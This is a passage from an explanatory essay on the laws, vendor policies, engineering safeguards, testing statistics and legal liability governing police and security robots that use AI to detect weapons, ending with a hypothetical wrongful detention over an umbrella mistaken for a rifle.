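The Pentagon's directive does not bind police. In July 2016, after hours of failed negotiations with a gunman, Dallas police improvised a weapon by fixing about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot. They drove the robot close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers. People had identified the gunman and judged the threat, so the case is a precedent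 for delivering force by robot, not for letting software decide who is dangerous.

A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get their elected governing body's approval for a policy on military equipment, including ground robots. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other use of force would do. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it, and the police said they had no plan to fit guns to the robots. A week later, after protests, the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

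Both versions kept a person in control. The vote was about whether distance makes killing too easy. The law that led to the vote is mainly meant to stop police from acquiring such machines without public debate, and it does not specify how many false alarms a city should accept.

Other American rules also cover only part of the problem. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator authorises it. North Dakota bars its police from arming drones with lethal weapons, but its 2015 law did not ban less lethal ones such as tear gas. New York City requires its police to publish policies on their surveillance technology. None of these laws sets an accuracy standard for software that officers use to detect whether someone has a gun.

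### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to regulating the threat judgment itself. It forbids police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a specific and imminent threat to life. Even then, they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. The Act also bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

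For systems it classes as high-risk, the act requires logs, accuracy testing and human oversight, and overseers must be aware of automation bias. Two competent people must each verify a match from remote face recognition before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities, the agencies most likely to detain someone because of a match, are exempt from the second check where it is disproportionate under national or EU law. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

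The high-risk list does not clearly cover software that recognises guns without identifying people. If such software is not covered, a false match with a wanted man's face would come under much stricter rules than a false alarm about a rifle, though either error could bring armed officers.

Companies that break the prohibitions in the EU AI Act face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army handed one of its robots to the police, the act would apply to it, even if the robot were unchanged.

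### A seller's ban on weapons

In principles quoted by NHPR, Boston Dynamics says it refuses to work with anyone who wants to use its robots "as weapons or autonomous targeting systems". It also requires American police customers to write and publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start. The company did not answer when reporters asked what happens to a customer who breaks these terms.

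The company can enforce such a ban by turning away buyers who ask for a gun mount, and by refusing repairs, software updates and further robots to those who add one later. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute objects that none of this helps while the misuse is going on. He told FedScoop that if immigration agents used the robots to corral people, the only checks besides the agent with the controller would be the way the government had set up the network and lawsuits afterwards.

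The company could in principle build in a remote off switch, but it would need to monitor its customers' operations to know when to use it, and a thief who gained control of the switch could disable every robot during a rescue. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable systems that American forces depend on unless the government approves. The Pentagon also took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons. A smaller supplier might decide that such limits are not worth the risk.

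Leaving a capability out of a robot is a stronger limit than forbidding its use. Boston Dynamics said the robot dogs at the 2026 World Cup had no face recognition, so a guard could not have switched it on. The customer could still send the video to another program that recognizes faces, so limits on a robot have to cover its data as well.

### Limits built into the machine

The most useful technical limit is to separate detection from the use of force. The detector should be able to send an alert but have no electronic connection to a weapon, a gripper or the command that makes the robot charge at someone. A person has to use a separate control to apply force. This prevents a false alarm from causing an injury by itself, but the person can still use the control without looking first.

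The approval should also expire. Suppose an operator approves a restraint, but a poor radio link delays the command by two seconds. A man running at six metres a second has moved 12 metres by then, and someone else may be standing where he was. If each approval applies to one tracked person and expires after half a second, the robot will ignore the late command. The operator will sometimes miss a chance to stop an attacker, but that is usually a better error than restraining the wrong person.

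Limits on where and when a robot operates keep it in conditions its owner has tested. A patrol robot might send alerts only inside the fence at night, when nobody should be there. Without satellite navigation, the robot may misjudge its position, so it should stop when it is unsure where it is.

A robot can detect a broken link if its controller sends it a short signal several times a second. If the signal stops, an armed robot should lock its weapon. Its other responses should depend on its job, because a robot that freezes in a doorway may block people from escaping.

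Robots that balance on two legs are harder to stop safely. A wheeled robot usually stays standing when its power is cut, but a humanoid collapses, so an emergency stop could injure someone by dropping a 70-kilogram machine on a child. Engineers therefore need a controlled stop in which the robot crouches or sits before its motors switch off. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes voluntary technical standards, has been drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that have to keep their balance actively. Its 2014 standard for personal care robots excludes robots that apply military or public force. Neither set of requirements suits a robot bodyguard well, since it would have to seize one person firmly while being gentle with everyone nearby.

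Robots also need protection against takeover. In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw in several Unitree robots that let someone nearby take control of them via Bluetooth, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others. Owners should insist on encrypted links, individual passwords and robots that accept updates only from a verified source. A speed or force limit in separate hardware may hold even after an intruder has taken over the main computer.

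### Logs and independent tests

A log should let an investigator reconstruct what people knew when they acted. It should include the picture the software analysed, its score, the threshold, the software version, and the times at which each person opened, approved, cancelled or forwarded the alert. A saved video alone would not show whether the operator had seen the whole picture or a thumbnail. The owner also needs to set a date for deleting records of harmless people, because otherwise the system will accumulate records of everyone who walked past.

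Buyers need published error rates from testers whom the seller does not control, and the tests have to be big enough. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of testing n harmless people without a single false alarm is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 / r. A perfect result therefore supports only a limited claim:

| Harmless people tested, with no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
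|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A detector that scans 300 volunteers without a false alarm could still raise 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 passengers. Similarly, a detector that finds all 60 dummy weapons in a test could still miss 5 percent of weapons. These figures assume that the people in the test resemble those at the site and that each person is an independent trial, so filming one volunteer 300 times is not equivalent to testing 300 volunteers.

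### Who answers for a wrongful detention

Suppose a robot patrols an American railway station and its software marks a man's folded umbrella as a rifle. An operator in a control room sees one blurred picture and approves the alert after four seconds. Two transit police officers handcuff the man for forty minutes before letting him go, and he wants to know who is responsible.

The operator is the easiest person to blame because he made the last mistake before the police became involved. Blaming him is fair if he ignored an instruction to check a second camera. But if his employer gave him one picture and expected an answer within five seconds, he did roughly what the job allowed. The man could sue him for negligence, but an employer often has to pay for harm its staff cause at work.

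The officers needed reasonable suspicion to stop the man. If the handcuffs and the long wait turned the stop into an arrest, they needed probable cause, a higher standard. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court let officers rely on another department's bulletin as long as the people who issued it had grounds for suspicion. By that reasoning, passing a weak alert through a dispatcher does not make it stronger. The officers may still avoid paying damages through qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right.

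Error rates also matter to reasonable suspicion, although courts have not set a percentage for it and a picture of what looks like a rifle gives officers more than a statistic to act on. A judge who knew that 22 of every 23 such stops involved harmless people, as in the earlier example of a reviewed alert, might still ask why the officers did not look at the man's hands before taking out handcuffs.

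The agency chose the system, the staffing and the procedure, so it had the best chance of preventing the mistake. But under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a local government does not have to pay for a violation of constitutional rights merely because it employs the person responsible. The man must show that a policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training counts only if it amounts to deliberate indifference, which is hard to prove from one incident. A log of fifty earlier false alarms that nobody acted on would help him a great deal. The Kenwood students' lawsuit may show how readily courts will accept such arguments about AI alerts.

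The robot's maker can reply that the legs, camera and radio all worked. That is a good answer if the agency installed the detector itself, but not if the maker sold the robot and detector together and never tested the detector while the robot was walking, when the shaking camera may have blurred the umbrella.

The software supplier, which trained the detector and probably recommended its threshold, will say that it sold an aid for human reviewers and warned customers about false alarms. That warning carries less weight if the supplier's salespeople promised near-perfect accuracy. American courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product, which affects whether the man must prove carelessness or only a defect. A new EU directive treats software sold from 9 December 2026 as a product. But it compensates people for physical or medically recognised psychological injury and for damaged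 property or data, so the man might receive nothing for forty minutes in handcuffs.

Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly take the blame, but this man could blame at least four parties, each of which can point to a real mistake by another. The agency can prevent much of this dispute by stating in its contracts, before the robot's first patrol, who sets the threshold, who tests the detector at the station, who keeps the logs and who compensates anyone the robot wrongly detains. It could also promise to pay first and recover the money from its suppliers afterwards, so that the man would not have to work out which company's software misidentified his umbrella as a rifle.
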